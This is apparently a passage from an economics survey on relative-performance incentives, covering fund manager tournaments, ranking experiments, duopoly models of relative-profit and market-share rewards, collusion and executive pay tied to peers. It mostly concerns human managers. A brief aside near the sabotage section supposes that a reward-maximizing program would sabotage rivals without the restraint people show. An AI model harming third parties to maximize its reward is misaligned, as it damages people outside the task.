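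Managers may also respond in opposite ways to the same midyear return if some have to beat an index and others have to beat their peers. Taylor's model predicts that losers gamble when managers chase an outside benchmark, and that winners gamble when managers compete against one another. Faff's *Tournament Behavior in Australian Superannuation Funds* tested this prediction on Australian pension funds from 1989 to 2001, and the data generally supported it.

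### What the manager's contract adds

Lee and colleagues studied managers' own contracts, whereas studies of the tournament usually assume that managers want what their fund company wants, which is new money. Using data on 3,265 American funds between 2000 and 2013, they found that managers close to their benchmark raise risk the most. They grouped the funds by whether managers had a clearly stated benchmark for their bonus, a vaguely stated one, or no performance pay. Managers with a clear benchmark shifted their risk the most, while those without performance pay didn't shift it.

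Drifting risk can't easily explain this comparison, since portfolios should drift regardless of the manager's contract. When the researchers replaced each fund's benchmark with a randomly chosen one, the effect disappeared. It remained when they left out any single year, so unlike the result of Kempf and colleagues, it doesn't seem to depend on the state of the market. Once they controlled for a fund's distance from its benchmark, its position relative to the median fund no longer mattered.

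However, fund companies choose their contracts, and a company that offers large bonuses may also attract managers who like to gamble. Lee and colleagues matched funds with and without performance pay on observable characteristics and interpret the remaining difference as an effect of the contract, but matching can't rule out a difference in temperament. Two other results give some support to the incentive explanation. Managers who had invested their own money in the fund shifted risk less, and because they share in the fund's losses, part of their reward is absolute profit. Managers with longer tenure also shifted risk less after a poor previous year.

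Investors pay for the extra risk. Lee and colleagues estimate the cost at about $26 billion a year.

Their results resemble those of Chen and colleagues more than the different theories would suggest. In one study, managers near the benchmark raise their risk the most, and in the other, funds at the top and the bottom cut their risk more than those in the middle. Both imply that managers whose result is still undecided often take the most risk in the second half of the year. Kaniel and Parham found something similar in 2017. Managers who had just missed the *Wall Street Journal*'s published list of top funds increased their tracking error, apparently to get on it.

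The two studies differ on managers who are far behind. Chen and colleagues found that the further behind a fund was, the more it reduced its risk on average. Lee and colleagues looked at the funds that increased their risk the most and found that very poor results went with more risk. Both findings can be true if most failing managers reduce risk and a few take much more to try to save their jobs.

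Field data therefore don't support a general rule that managers who are behind in June raise their fund's total volatility. There is better evidence that managers with a one-sided bonus take more risk when they are close to the result that triggers it, and that managers of funds with an unusually large lead become more cautious as December approaches. The effect of job risk is plausible but harder to separate from drift, and the evidence on tracking error is mixed.

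### Rank without a prize

A real ranking affects a manager's pay, career and pride at once. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) separated these motives in experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students.

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) describe the main game in detail in an earlier draft. Each professional began with €90 and, in each of eight rounds, divided their wealth between a safe asset and a risky one. The safe asset paid 1.5% a round, and the risky one paid 3.6% on average with a standard deviation of 15.9%. Players could borrow at the safe rate to put up to twice their wealth into the risky asset. At that limit, their expected return was 5.7% a round with a standard deviation of nearly 32%. At the end, each had a 20% chance of receiving their final amount in cash. Students played for stakes a third as large.

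The researchers put the players in groups of six and varied only what they learned and how they earned money:

| Treatment | Information after each round | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Own result only | Final wealth |
| Ranking | An anonymous table of everybody's wealth and place | Final wealth |
| Tournament | The same kind of table | Nothing for below-average players, and a sum that depends on rank for the others |

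In the baseline, players were paid for absolute profit. The ranking treatment paid them the same way but also showed them a ranking table, so a player who cared only about money had no reason to act differently. But professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see the table, and also in the tournament, where rank affected pay. Students who were behind took more risk only in the tournament.

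In the draft, which covered the first 204 professionals, paying them by rank didn't make them take more risk than the table alone did. In the published version, Kirchler and colleagues report that the effect of rank was the same for men and women and didn't depend on whether the instructions described the task as an investment or in abstract terms.

The table showed the other players' earnings as well as their ranks, so a player could have taken it as evidence that risk was paying off. But students saw the same information and didn't respond to it, which makes this explanation less likely. The researchers attribute the professionals' behaviour to a desire to see themselves as better than others. They leave open whether the finance industry teaches people to care about rank or attracts those who already do. Professionals also differ from students in age, income and experience, and played for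 more money, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in finance.

If the finding holds outside the laboratory, a regulator who abolished rank-based bonuses but kept the league tables would remove only part of the incentive. The finding also makes the field evidence harder to interpret, because managers who take more risk after a bad half-year may be responding to the ranking itself as well as to the money attached to it.

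### Public names and other people's money

The table in these experiments was anonymous, unlike newspaper lists of star managers. In *Social Status and Risk-Taking in Investment Decisions*, Lindner, Kirchler and colleagues (2019) used the same game but told some groups at the start that they would publicly name the winner, or the player in last place, at the end. Payment still depended only on final wealth. Students who heard this announcement took more risk on average than students who saw only the anonymous table, and came close to the professionals' level. Among these students, those who were behind took more risk than those ahead. The announcement had little further effect on the risk taken by professionals, who had already raised it in response to the anonymous table.

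Lindner and colleagues had a sample of 864 students and 330 professionals in total, but they took the groups without public announcements from the earlier experiment. The study therefore extends that experiment and does not replicate it independently.

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Delegated Decision Making and Social Competition in the Finance Industry*, asked what professionals do with somebody else's savings. They recruited clients who put up their own money and agreed in writing to bear any losses. In an online experiment with 805 American professionals, the computer placed each player in a group of six with starting amounts of $54, $49.50, $45 and so on down to $31.50. The player then chose between a certain gain of $2.25 and a gamble that won $9 with 75% probability and lost $18 with 25%. The average is the same:

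0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 18 = 2.25

A win moved a player up two places in the ranking, a loss moved them down four, and the certain gain covered only half the distance to the next place. The computer assigned the starting places at random and reshuffled them after every round, so the players at the bottom were not there because of their own earlier risks, whereas the field studies can't rule out that earlier risks led to a low ranking.

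Professionals who were behind in the ranking took more risk with their own money than those who were ahead. They did the same with their clients' money if their pay rose and fell with the clients' results. This difference in risk-taking with clients' money shrank but remained when the researchers made the client more visible on the screen, and it disappeared when they paid the professionals a flat amount.

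They found the same in a laboratory experiment with another 160 professionals, who each invested for two clients with €1,000 apiece. Showing players an anonymous ranking made those who were behind take more risk than the others under tournament pay, but not under flat pay. Rank alone therefore changed behaviour in the original game, where players still earned more if they invested well, but not when their pay didn't depend on the result.

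Banning rank-based bonuses would not necessarily stop fund managers from taking more risk when they are behind. In the online experiment, even professionals who simply shared their clients' gains and losses did this. Flat pay stopped it, but flat pay also removes the financial reason to invest well.

Clients may not mind extra risk if they care about rank as much as their manager does. To find out whether they do, Kirchler and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people from the general population, 125 finance professionals, 120 professional athletes and 104 academics. The finance professionals reported a much stronger wish to outperform others than the general population did, close to that of the athletes. They also reported a different attitude to risk than the general population, and when they chose for clients in the online experiment, they followed their own attitude rather than what they believed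 the clients wanted.

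## What market-share and relative-profit rewards do in a duopoly

In the Cournot duopoly described earlier, each firm's quantity affects the other's profit, whereas fund managers who gamble to climb a ranking leave their competitors' returns largely unchanged. The margin on each unit is 120 minus the two firms' total quantity. With absolute-profit rewards, each firm sells 40 units and earns 1,600.

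### From joint monopoly to price war

Now reward firm 1 with its own profit minus a fraction λ of its rival's:

R₁ = π₁ − λπ₂ = (q₁ − λq₂) × (120 − q₁ − q₂)

As before, selling one more unit earns firm 1 the margin and costs it q₁ on its other sales. The lower margin also costs the rival q₂, which now adds λq₂ to firm 1's reward. The reward peaks where these effects cancel:

(120 − q₁ − q₂) − q₁ + λq₂ = 0

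If both firms have the same λ, they sell the same quantity q, and the condition becomes 120 − 3q + λq = 0, or

q = 120 / (3 − λ)

At λ = 0 this gives the Cournot quantity of 40. At λ = −1, each firm's reward is the sum of both profits, as if the same people owned both firms, and each sells 30 units, the joint monopoly quantity. At λ = 1, each firm cares only about the difference between the two profits. Each then sells 60 units at cost, so neither makes a profit, as under perfect competition.

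Each firm's profit is 14,400 × (1 − λ) / (3 − λ)², which falls faster as λ rises. Raising λ from 0 to ½ lowers each firm's profit by 448, and raising it from ½ to 1 lowers profit by another 1,152.

A market-share reward can make the firms sell even more. Suppose each firm's reward is its profit plus a bonus for every percentage point of market share. If the bonus per point is more than 144 units of profit, each firm sells more than 60 units and loses money on every one.

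### A firm that doesn't retreat

The difference between profits looks like a poor goal for anyone who wants to make money, since two firms that pursue it earn nothing. But suppose only firm 1 has λ = 1 and firm 2 simply maximizes its own profit. Firm 1's condition is then

120 − 2q₁ = 0

The rival's quantity has dropped out, so firm 1 sells 60 units whatever firm 2 does.

If both firms start at 40 units and firm 1 expands to 60, the margin falls to 20. Firm 1's profit falls from 1,600 to 1,200 and firm 2's from 1,600 to 800. Firm 1 has given up 400 to cost its rival 800, which is the spite effect. Firm 2 now does best by cutting its sales to 30, which raises the margin to 30. Firm 2 then earns 900 and firm 1 earns 1,800.

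Firm 1 ends up with two thirds of the market and more profit than it would have made by trying to maximize profit. It gains only because firm 2 cuts its output. Had firm 2 stayed at 40 units, firm 1 would have made a profit of only 1,200. The two firms' joint profit falls from 3,200 to 2,700, so firm 1's extra profit comes from its rival, while buyers gain from the lower price.

This is also the outcome of the Stackelberg model, in which one firm commits to a quantity before the other chooses. A profit maximizer that could move first would also choose 60. The relative-profit reward has the same effect as moving first, provided the rival knows about the reward and believes it.

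### Owners who choose the reward

Owners who care only about profit may still gain by hiring a manager who wants to beat the competition. Economists call this strategic delegation. The owners of each firm choose a manager's contract, both contracts become known, and the managers then compete in the market. Vickers worked out a version in 1985, and two more were published in 1987, one by Sklivas and one by Fershtman and Judd (*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*). *Strategic incentives for market share* (Ritz, 2005) traces the underlying idea to Thomas Schelling, who in 1960 gave the example of openly handing authority to a military commander whose motivation everyone knows.

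In Vickers's model, each manager's reward is profit plus a bonus for each unit sold. *Delegation and Firms' Ability to Collude* (Lambertini and Trombetta, 1998) sets out this model in a form that fits the two firms here. A bonus of 30 per unit makes a manager act as if each unit cost 30 less to make. If only firm 1 offers this bonus, it sells 60 units and its rival sells 30, and their profits are again 1,800 and 900.

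The rival's owners can do the same. When both sets of owners choose their bonuses, they settle on 24 per unit. Each manager sells 48 units at a margin of 24, and each firm earns 1,152. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more by offering a bonus whether its rival offers none (1,800 against 1,600) or offers one (1,152 against 900), but both firms would earn more if neither offered one.

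Fershtman and Judd use sales revenue instead of units sold. If a unit costs 30 to make, the owners base 20% of the manager's incentive on profit and 80% on revenue. The manager then counts only 20% of the production cost, or 6 per unit, which has the same effect as a bonus of 24 per unit. If a unit costs less than 24, the owners penalize profit, because a manager who ignores costs altogether is still not aggressive enough.

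The owners in these models want only profit. A manager who pursues sales at the expense of profit may still be doing what the owners intended, although it could easily look like mismanagement.

### Which contract costs the owners least

The same reasoning applies to other rewards. What matters to an owner is how far the rival manager retreats. Suppose the rival cuts its sales by r units for each extra unit the firm sells. The margin then falls by only 1 − r, and with equal quantities the owner's profit peaks where 120 − 3q + rq = 0, or

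q = 120 / (3 − r)

This is the formula for the λ rewards with r in place of λ. The more the rival retreats, the more aggressive a manager the owner wants. Both owners reason this way, so contracts that make managers retreat readily lead to lower profits for both.

A sales bonus makes a manager sell more at every level of the rival's sales, but the manager still cuts back by half a unit for each unit the rival adds. With r = ½, each firm sells 48 units.

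With a relative-profit reward, the manager cuts output by (1 − λ)/2 for each unit the rival adds, because a lower margin also reduces the rival's profit. Comparing the two formulas shows that owners of equal firms want λ = r. Substituting (1 − λ)/2 for r gives λ = ⅓ and an output of 45 units each.

A market-share bonus falls in between. When the rival adds a unit, the manager wants to sell less because the margin has dropped, but each unit withdrawn makes the next one more valuable in terms of share. If B is the bonus for having the whole market and Q is total sales, a manager of one of two equal firms cuts back by 1/(2 + B/Q²). The owners' best bonus makes B/Q² equal to r, so

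r = 1 / (2 + r)

which gives r = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Each firm sells 46.4 units, and the manager's bonus is worth about 36 units of profit per percentage point of share.

The table compares these contracts using figures calculated for the two firms in the example. The calculations assume that each firm's owners choose the bonus or weight that is best for them.

| Manager's reward | Weight the owners choose | Units per firm | Margin | Profit per firm | Buyers' gain |
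|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | None | 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Profit minus a fraction of the rival's | ⅓ | 45 | 30 | 1,350 | 4,050 |
| Profit plus market share | 36 per percentage point | 46.4 | 27.2 | 1,262 | 4,307 |
| Profit plus units sold | 24 per unit | 48 | 24 | 1,152 | 4,608 |

The published results agree. Ritz's general formula gives 46.4 units for this market. He also calculates that market-share contracts raise the buyers' gain by 34.6% over Cournot and that sales contracts raise it by 44.0%, as in the table. Jansen, van Lier and van Witteloostuijn (2007), in *A note on strategic delegation*, independently find that market-share contracts earn owners more than sales contracts but less than Cournot. Meccheri and Fanti (2012), in *Managerial delegation schemes under centralised unionisation*, summarize later comparisons in which owners usually do better with relative-profit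 contracts than with sales contracts, while buyers do worse.

The reward with the most hostile wording leaves the firms with the most profit. Ritz explains this seemingly odd result by separating two effects of a contract. It can make a manager more aggressive, and it can make a manager less likely to give way to pressure from the rival's owners. A sales bonus has only the first effect, while market-share and relative-profit rewards have both. When neither manager gives way easily, both firms' owners gain less from aggression.

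For the same reason, owners who can choose between a sales bonus and a market-share bonus should choose market share whatever the rival does. Switching from a sales bonus to a market-share bonus raises a firm's profit from 1,152 to about 1,384 if its rival uses a sales bonus, and from 1,081 to 1,262 if its rival uses a market-share bonus. When the two firms use different bonuses, the one with the market-share bonus gets about 56% of the market.

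The profit of 1,350 depends on owners setting λ at ⅓ because they want profit. If a regulator or the designer of a simulation instead sets λ at 1 for both firms, competition drives profit to zero.

### How far the numbers carry over

The profit of 1,350 is also only one of many possible outcomes. In *Competition and the Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, Chirco, Colombo and Scrimitore (2009) show that two firms with identical products have a range of equilibria under relative-profit contracts. In the example, λ = 0.6 for firm 1 and λ = 1/7 for firm 2 is an equilibrium, with profits of 1,575 and 1,125. At the far end of the range, λ is 1 for firm 1 and 0 for firm 2, and the profits are 1,800 and 900. In every case the firms together sell 90 units and earn 2,700, so the contracts determine which firm gets the larger share.

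This makes the conflict much like a game of chicken, in which the firm that commits first gets the larger profit. Against a firm already committed to λ = 1, the best reply is to maximize profit and accept 900, because answering with λ = 1 would earn nothing. With three or more firms, according to Chirco and colleagues, there is a single equilibrium instead of a range.

The distortion also shrinks as the number of firms grows. Fershtman and Judd prove that owners then move toward rewarding profit alone. In the example, the best sales bonus is 24 per unit with two or three firms, 10.7 with ten and 1.2 with a hundred. A monopolist also rewards profit alone because it has no rival to influence, so strategic delegation matters in markets with a few large firms.

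When the firms have different costs, sales bonuses increase the lower-cost firm's market share. In an example where firm 2's costs are 12 higher per unit, firm 1 has 58% of the market if managers maximize profit, and 63% with the sales bonuses the owners would choose. Fershtman and Judd count this shift toward the lower-cost firm as a gain in efficiency, on top of the gain from higher output.

The ranking of contracts can also change when a trade union sets wages. In Meccheri and Fanti's model, the union sets one wage for the whole industry after seeing the managers' contracts. Sales contracts are the most profitable if the firms' products are neither close substitutes nor strong complements. The union sets a lower wage when managers have sales contracts, unless the products are close substitutes.

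### When firms set prices

All the results so far depend on the rival retreating when a firm competes aggressively. But a rival that sets prices usually responds to a price cut by cutting its own prices.

Suppose two firms set prices for products that are imperfect substitutes, so that a firm's margin falls by 1 for each unit it sells and by ½ for each unit its rival sells. If one firm raises its price by 1, a profit-maximizing rival raises its own by ¼. Each firm's owners therefore want a manager who keeps prices high. Fershtman and Judd find that owners in this position discourage sales instead of rewarding them.

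Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, worked out what happens with rewards based on the two firms' profits. For the example, their formulas give these results:

| How the firms compete | λ chosen by the owners | Margin | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| On price, rewarded for profit | – | 40 | 2,133 |
| On price, contracts chosen by owners | −⅓ | 45 | 2,250 |
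| On quantity, contracts chosen by owners | +⅕ | 45 | 2,250 |
| On quantity, rewarded for profit | – | 48 | 2,304 |
| Joint monopoly | – | 60 | 2,400 |

Owners subtract a fifth of the rival's profit from the manager's reward when managers set quantities, and add a third of the rival's profit when managers set prices. Prices and quantities end up the same in both cases. Delegation lowers each firm's profit by 54 when managers set quantities and raises it by 117 when they set prices, so only the quantity-setting firms are in a prisoner's dilemma.

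Differentiation also reduces how much owners lose from relative-profit contracts. Quantity-setting owners lose 2% of their profit here, compared with 16% when the products are identical. If demand for the two products were unrelated, the contracts would make no difference.

Miller and Pazgal point out that the sign of λ depends on how the rival competes. If firm 1 sets a price and firm 2 sets a quantity, firm 1's owners want an aggressive manager, because a rival that sets quantity responds by producing less, while firm 2's owners want a mild one. This reversal is less certain for market-share bonuses, since Jansen and colleagues report that their model gives similar results under price and quantity competition.

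A contract that adds part of the rival's profit to a manager's pay rewards relative performance, but its effect is collusive. *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2020) compares it with tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high because each expects a price war if it cheats. In the example, profit-maximizing firms could sustain a profit of 2,250 through tacit collusion even if they valued next period's profit at only 14% of this period's. With the contracts, they earn the same profit without threats or an agreement between them. Delbono and Lambertini think antitrust authorities should take an interest, and Fershtman and Judd left such contracts out of their model partly because the contracts might be illegal.

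### Secret and changeable contracts

Delegation influences a rival only if the rival knows the contract and expects it to last. Suppose firm 1 announces that its manager has λ = 1, and firm 2 believes it and cuts its sales to 30. Firm 1's owners can quietly tell the manager to maximize profit instead. The manager would then sell 45, the most profitable quantity against 30, and firm 1 would earn 2,025 instead of 1,800. Firm 2 can foresee this, so it has no reason to cut its sales, and both firms end up selling 40.

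Katz made this criticism in 1991, and Ritz reports that it covers contracts that rivals can't see or that owners can renegotiate. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* applies it to manufacturers that sell through independent distributors. In that setting, the strategic effects vanish unless the parties can credibly guarantee that they have no hidden agreement. According to the paper, such guarantees are virtually impossible to maintain.

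Fershtman and Judd had already defended the theory by arguing that contracts last a long time and that managers would learn each other's incentives through repeated play. Delbono and Lambertini have since pointed out that large corporations have to disclose how they pay their managers. Ritz cites theoretical work in which even secret contracts have some commitment value. He also cites an experiment in which noisy information about a rival's move destroyed the advantage of committing first for inexperienced players but not for experienced ones. But he accepts that the theory still depends crucially on contracts not being renegotiated.

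A firm that lets a trained program make its sales decisions faces the same difficulty. Competitors can't reliably infer the program's reward from its behaviour, and the firm can retrain the program whenever they start to yield.

Rigid contracts would also remove the reason for these bonuses. If demand were perfectly predictable, owners could order their managers to sell 40 units. A manager under such an order can't cut output in response to a rival, so the rival's owners would gain nothing from aggression, and the Cournot outcome, with its profit of 1,600, would again be an equilibrium. Fershtman and Judd answer that owners don't know demand in advance and need managers who can adjust to it. Their case for bonuses is therefore weaker in a market where demand changes little.

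### Rewards and the temptation to collude

When the same two firms meet again and again, they may collude without any help from their contracts. Suppose each sells the monopoly quantity of 30 as long as the other does, and after any breach both go back to their one-period equilibrium for good. Whether this holds depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a reward of 1 in the next period. The firms can sustain collusion if

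δ ≥ (reward from a breach − reward from colluding) / (reward from a breach − reward after the collapse)

A firm rewarded for profit earns 2,025 in the period when it breaches the agreement, compared with 1,800 per period while colluding and 1,600 per period after collusion collapses. The threshold discount factor is therefore 225/425, or 0.53.

When both firms have λ = ½, colluding gives each a reward of 1,800 − 900 = 900. A firm that breaks the agreement sells 52.5 units and earns 1,969 while its rival's profit drops to 1,125, so the firm that broke it gets a reward of 1,406. After the agreement collapses, each firm earns 1,152 and gets a reward of 576. The threshold rises to 0.61.

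| λ for both firms | Lowest discount factor that sustains collusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 |
| ⅓ | 0.57 |
| ½ | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 |

These thresholds follow from the model in Guigou and de Lamirande's *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes* (2015), which describes two opposing forces. A relative-profit reward makes cheating more attractive, because cheating also hurts the rival. But it also makes the price war after a breach more destructive, which discourages cheating. With equal weights, the first force is stronger. In work whose abstract Sokol reposted, Matsumura and Matsushima also conclude that more weight on relative performance destabilizes collusion.

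Unequal weights can partly undo this. If one manager has λ = 1 and the other λ = 0, they can collude by letting the first manager's firm sell 40 units and the second's 20. The threshold is 0.57, lower than the 0.61 for two managers with λ = ½, although the average weight is the same. An agent that wants only to beat its rival can therefore still collude with one that wants only its own profit, because the second doesn't care about earning less than the first.

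Sales bonuses have no such effect on managers who collude, because a bonus acts like a lower production cost. Lambertini and Trombetta show that the threshold stays at 0.53. Owners can also collude over the contracts by charging each manager 30 for every unit sold, which brings sales down to the monopoly level. That agreement is harder to sustain, with a threshold of 0.61. An owner who cheats by paying a bonus of 37.5 instead can make 2,812, because the other firm's manager, still paying the charge, sells only 7.5 units. An agreement to offer no bonuses is much easier to sustain, and owners can avoid the prisoner's dilemma this way as long as they value profit next period at least 31% as much as profit now.

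When both firms have λ = 1, their contest is zero-sum, like a contest for market share, so they gain nothing by colluding. A side payment can't help, because there is no joint gain to divide. A joint monopoly, where each earns 1,800, is worth the same to them as a price war. Lundgren (2006), in *Method and Apparatus for Preventing Oligopoly Collusion*, patented a scheme based on this principle that ties managers' pay to their firm's profit relative to its competitors', so managers gain nothing from an industry-wide price agreement.

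Lundgren himself notes a gap in arguments of this kind, in a comment on tournaments. Rewards are zero-sum only over the outcomes they are based on, so a contest can be zero-sum in income and still leave the contestants with a common interest in working less. If both managers go home at noon, for example, neither falls behind.

The scheme also protects buyers by wiping out profit. Suppose each firm has fixed costs of 500 per period. If λ = 1, both firms lose 500 every period, and whichever runs out of money first leaves the other with a monopoly worth 3,600 before fixed costs. If λ = ½, both firms can pay their fixed costs, but they can also collude if they are patient enough. Whoever sets λ for both firms has to choose between the risk of monopoly and the risk of collusion, and the choice depends on how patient the firms are and how much they need to earn to survive.

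### What a third agent changes

With three agents, two can gain together at the third's expense even when the rewards add up to zero. Suppose each agent's reward is its own profit minus the average profit of the other two. No deal can benefit all three, so an industry-wide agreement on prices still gains them nothing. But the joint reward of any two rises whenever the third's falls.

The pair may not be able to use this advantage in an ordinary market. If three firms share the market in the example, a firm that sells 40 units never finishes below the average of the other two, however much those two sell in total. They would need some means other than their own output to push it below their average.

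Suppose each of two firms can spend 2 to destroy 3 of a third firm's money. If only one attacks, its reward falls by 0.5, because it pays the whole cost and only half of the victim's loss counts toward its reward. The bystander's reward rises by 2.5, because both other firms are poorer. If both attack, each attacker's reward rises by 2 and the victim's falls by 4. Each would rather leave the attack to the other, so the pair needs an agreement, or a habit of taking turns, to attack.

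## How firms behave when managers are paid against rivals

The duopoly results assume that managers do what their contracts reward. This assumption can be tested at large American companies, most of which now pay their chief executive partly for doing better than other firms. Economists call this relative performance evaluation, or relative pay. *The Effect of Relative Performance Evaluations*, in Strategic Finance, reports that the share of companies using it for top managers has risen from about 20% to 65% since 2006. The average chief executive with such a contract can earn roughly $7 million by outperforming the comparison firms. Relative pay could lead a manager to compete harder, to harm those firms or to buy rivals, and the evidence is much stronger for the first two.

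### Why boards use relative pay

Relative pay filters out luck that firms share, such as a pandemic that grounds every airline, which can reduce what a board must pay for effort. *Designing Managerial Incentives in Competitive Markets* (Ivars, 2026) models two firms whose managers either work or shirk. Suppose a manager succeeds 60% of the time with effort and 30% without, and needs $300,000 to make the effort worthwhile. A board that pays for success alone has to offer $1 million, because effort raises the chance of success by only 30 percentage points, and it pays $600,000 on average.

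Now suppose both firms depend on the same market, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If both managers work, there is a 16% chance that the firm succeeds and its rival fails. If the firm's own manager shirks, that chance falls to 4%. A bonus of $2.5 million for succeeding when the rival fails gives the manager the same incentive to work and costs the board only $400,000 on average.

The saving disappears if the two firms' results are unrelated. Ivars finds that the cheapest contract rewards joint success if one firm tends to do well when the other does badly. But he assumes neither manager can affect the other's result, which rules out sabotage.

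Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo (2020), in *Relative Performance Evaluation, Sabotage and Collusion*, drop that assumption. In their model, the manager has a relative-profit reward with weight α on a rival's profit and decides how aggressively the firm competes. If each unit of aggression costs the rival γ, the manager overshoots the most profitable level by αγ units, which costs the firm (αγ)²/2. The board must weigh that loss against the benefit of filtering out luck. The table gives the best weight when shared luck has a variance of 3, each firm's own luck has a variance of 1, and the model's risk-aversion parameter is 1.

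| What a unit of aggression costs the rival | Best weight on the rival's profit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.14 |

Comparing the firm with a broad index such as the S&P 500 avoids the problem but doesn't filter out luck specific to the industry.

Many boards accept that drawback. *Crushing the Competition* (Bongioanni, Pellegrino and Shen, 2025) analysed more than 350,000 executive contracts from 2006 to 2021 and found that only about 10% of their performance goals were relative. Of the firms with relative pay in 2021, roughly 40% compared themselves only with indices. Another 25% compared themselves with named competitors but tied less than a fifth of the contracts' value to that comparison.

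### Competing harder

A firm can name a competitor as a peer in its pay plan without the competitor naming it back. In *Relative performance evaluation and competitive aggressiveness*, Feichter, Moers and Timmermans (2022) compared large American firms by how far they and their peers had chosen each other. They counted competitive moves, such as price cuts, new products, lawsuits and acquisitions, using headlines from 2006 to 2017 from social media and about 19,000 news sources. The average firm made about 33 moves a year.

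Firms with the most overlap made about 36% more moves than firms with relative pay but no overlap, and their moves were 19% more varied. They also tended to spend more on advertising and had lower operating margins, as the duopoly model predicts when both managers subtract part of the other's profit. The pattern was stronger among peers in the same industry and among peers with similar grants or performance measures.

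Every firm in this comparison used relative pay, so the result can't come from a general difference between firms that use it and firms that don't. But two firms probably choose each other as benchmarks because they are close rivals, and close rivals may compete hard under any contract.

Bloomfield, Marvão and Spagnolo dealt with part of this problem by comparing each firm with itself in other years. In years when a firm outside a cartel based its chief executive's pay on performance relative to named peers, it had higher sales and costs relative to its assets, spent more per dollar of revenue, and advertised more. Pay based on performance relative to an index had no such association, as one would expect if managers respond to rivals they can hurt. A board might still adopt relative pay just when it has decided to expand, so the timing doesn't prove that the contract caused the expansion.

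Relative pay may also make firms more alike. *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Differentiation* argues that chief executives paid against peers avoid strategies that set their firms apart, because these carry risks that the comparison can't filter out. Consistent with this, the correlation between a firm's returns and its peers' rose more at firms with relative pay than at others.

Bongioanni and colleagues used a model of competition among listed American firms to compare the contracts with a world without relative pay. In the model, relative pay left consumers about 0.1% better off and reduced profits by about 0.1%. When they simulated contracts with more emphasis on relative performance, the combined gain to consumers and firms roughly doubled, from 0.05% to 0.1%. The effects are small because little of managers' pay depends on close rivals. The estimates also assume that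 firms compete only through quantities and prices, and that managers weigh rivals' profits exactly as their contracts do.

Some people will give up profit to beat a competitor even when nobody pays them to. In *Competitor Orientation*, J. Scott Armstrong and Fred Collopy (1996) asked participants in laboratory studies to choose between pricing plans for a company. When participants could see how each plan would affect a competitor's profit, more than 40% were willing to sacrifice some of their company's profit to beat or harm the competitor. The profits were hypothetical, so the figure may overstate how many managers would do the same with real money.

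Armstrong and Collopy also looked at 20 large American firms over several decades. Those that aimed for market share earned lower returns than those that aimed directly for profit. With only 20 firms, differences between their industries could easily account for the gap.

### Making rivals worse off

Companies don't publish figures on sabotage, but researchers can measure it in laboratory games that let players pay to reduce each other's output. Suppose that in a two-player contest, each unit added to a player's lead raises that player's chance of winning by one percentage point. If the winner gets $100 more than the loser, producing one more unit or destroying one of the rival's is worth $1. If the gap is $300, either act is worth $3. A wider gap should therefore lead to both more work and more sabotage.

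Irlenbusch and Harbring (2011) found both in repeated laboratory tournaments. Players also worked harder when they received higher wages, apparently in return for the employer's generosity. They destroyed less when the instructions called it "sabotage". A program that simply maximizes its reward would not respond to the label, so it may not show the same restraint.

The most detailed evidence of targeted harm by companies concerns share prices. In *Relative Performance Evaluation and Sabotage*, Bloomfield, Heinle and Timmermans (2021) studied 488 American firms and their peers from 2006 to 2016, looking at the days when a firm voluntarily published earnings guidance. Such guidance can also contain bad news about other companies, for example that demand is weakening across the industry.

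The researchers compared peers whose share price affected the chief executive's pay with peers whose profit did. Bad news can lower a share price immediately but usually has little effect on the profit a company reports that year. On disclosure days, shares in the first group did worse than shares in the second by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, or $20 million to $30 million for a company worth $10 billion. The gap remained when the researchers compared periods in which the same firm used the same peer's share price with periods in which it used that peer's profit.

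Nearly all these contracts pay by rank, so a manager gains most from harming a peer with almost the same result. If the firm's shares are up 8.0% for the year and a peer's are up 8.2%, a 0.3% fall in the peer's share price is enough to put the firm ahead. The same fall for a peer that was up 20% would not change the firm's rank. Bloomfield and colleagues found the largest effects among peers whose returns so far that year were similar to the disclosing firm's, especially towards the end of that firm's financial year. This pattern is harder to explain by how boards choose peers, since a board can't know in advance which peers will have returns close to the firm's.

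The strategy seems to have a drawback. On disclosure days, trading was lower in the shares of firms that paid managers on relative share price and higher in the shares of the affected peers. The researchers think the firms were giving investors more information about peers and less about themselves.

The published version, *Relative Performance Evaluation and Strategic Peer‐Harming Disclosures* (2024), adds that firms sometimes name the peers they harm. The resulting falls in those peers' share prices do not reverse, which suggests that the news was true. The peer's shareholders lose money, but later buyers pay a price that reflects more information, so harming a rival can benefit others, as a price war benefits customers.

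A firm can also weaken a rival by hiring its staff. Suppose an engineer would add $300,000 a year to a firm's profit before salary, and leaving would reduce the current employer's annual profit by $200,000, after the saved wages. A firm that maximizes profit would offer up to $300,000. If the hiring manager is paid on the firm's profit minus that employer's profit, the limit rises to $500,000. If the manager is paid on the firm's profit minus the average profit of ten peers, including that employer, the limit is $320,000.

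Bloomfield, Bourveau and colleagues (2025), in *Executive Incentives and Strategic Talent Acquisition*, tested for this with data from employees' résumés. Firms that paid managers relative to peers hired significantly more people from those peers than from other rivals in the industry. The difference was greatest for skilled and long-serving employees, who are hard to replace. In *Costly Sabotage*, a post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, the researchers add that the hiring picks up immediately after a rival joins the peer group and that the rival doesn't hire from the firm in return.

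They take the one-way hiring as evidence against an ordinary overlap in the skills the two firms need. But hiring could also run one way because a company moving into a competitor's business adds the competitor to its peer group and hires its experts at the same time, while the competitor has no need for the newcomer's staff. To tell these explanations apart, it would help to know whether the hires were worth their cost to the hiring firm.

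### Which boards avoid relative pay

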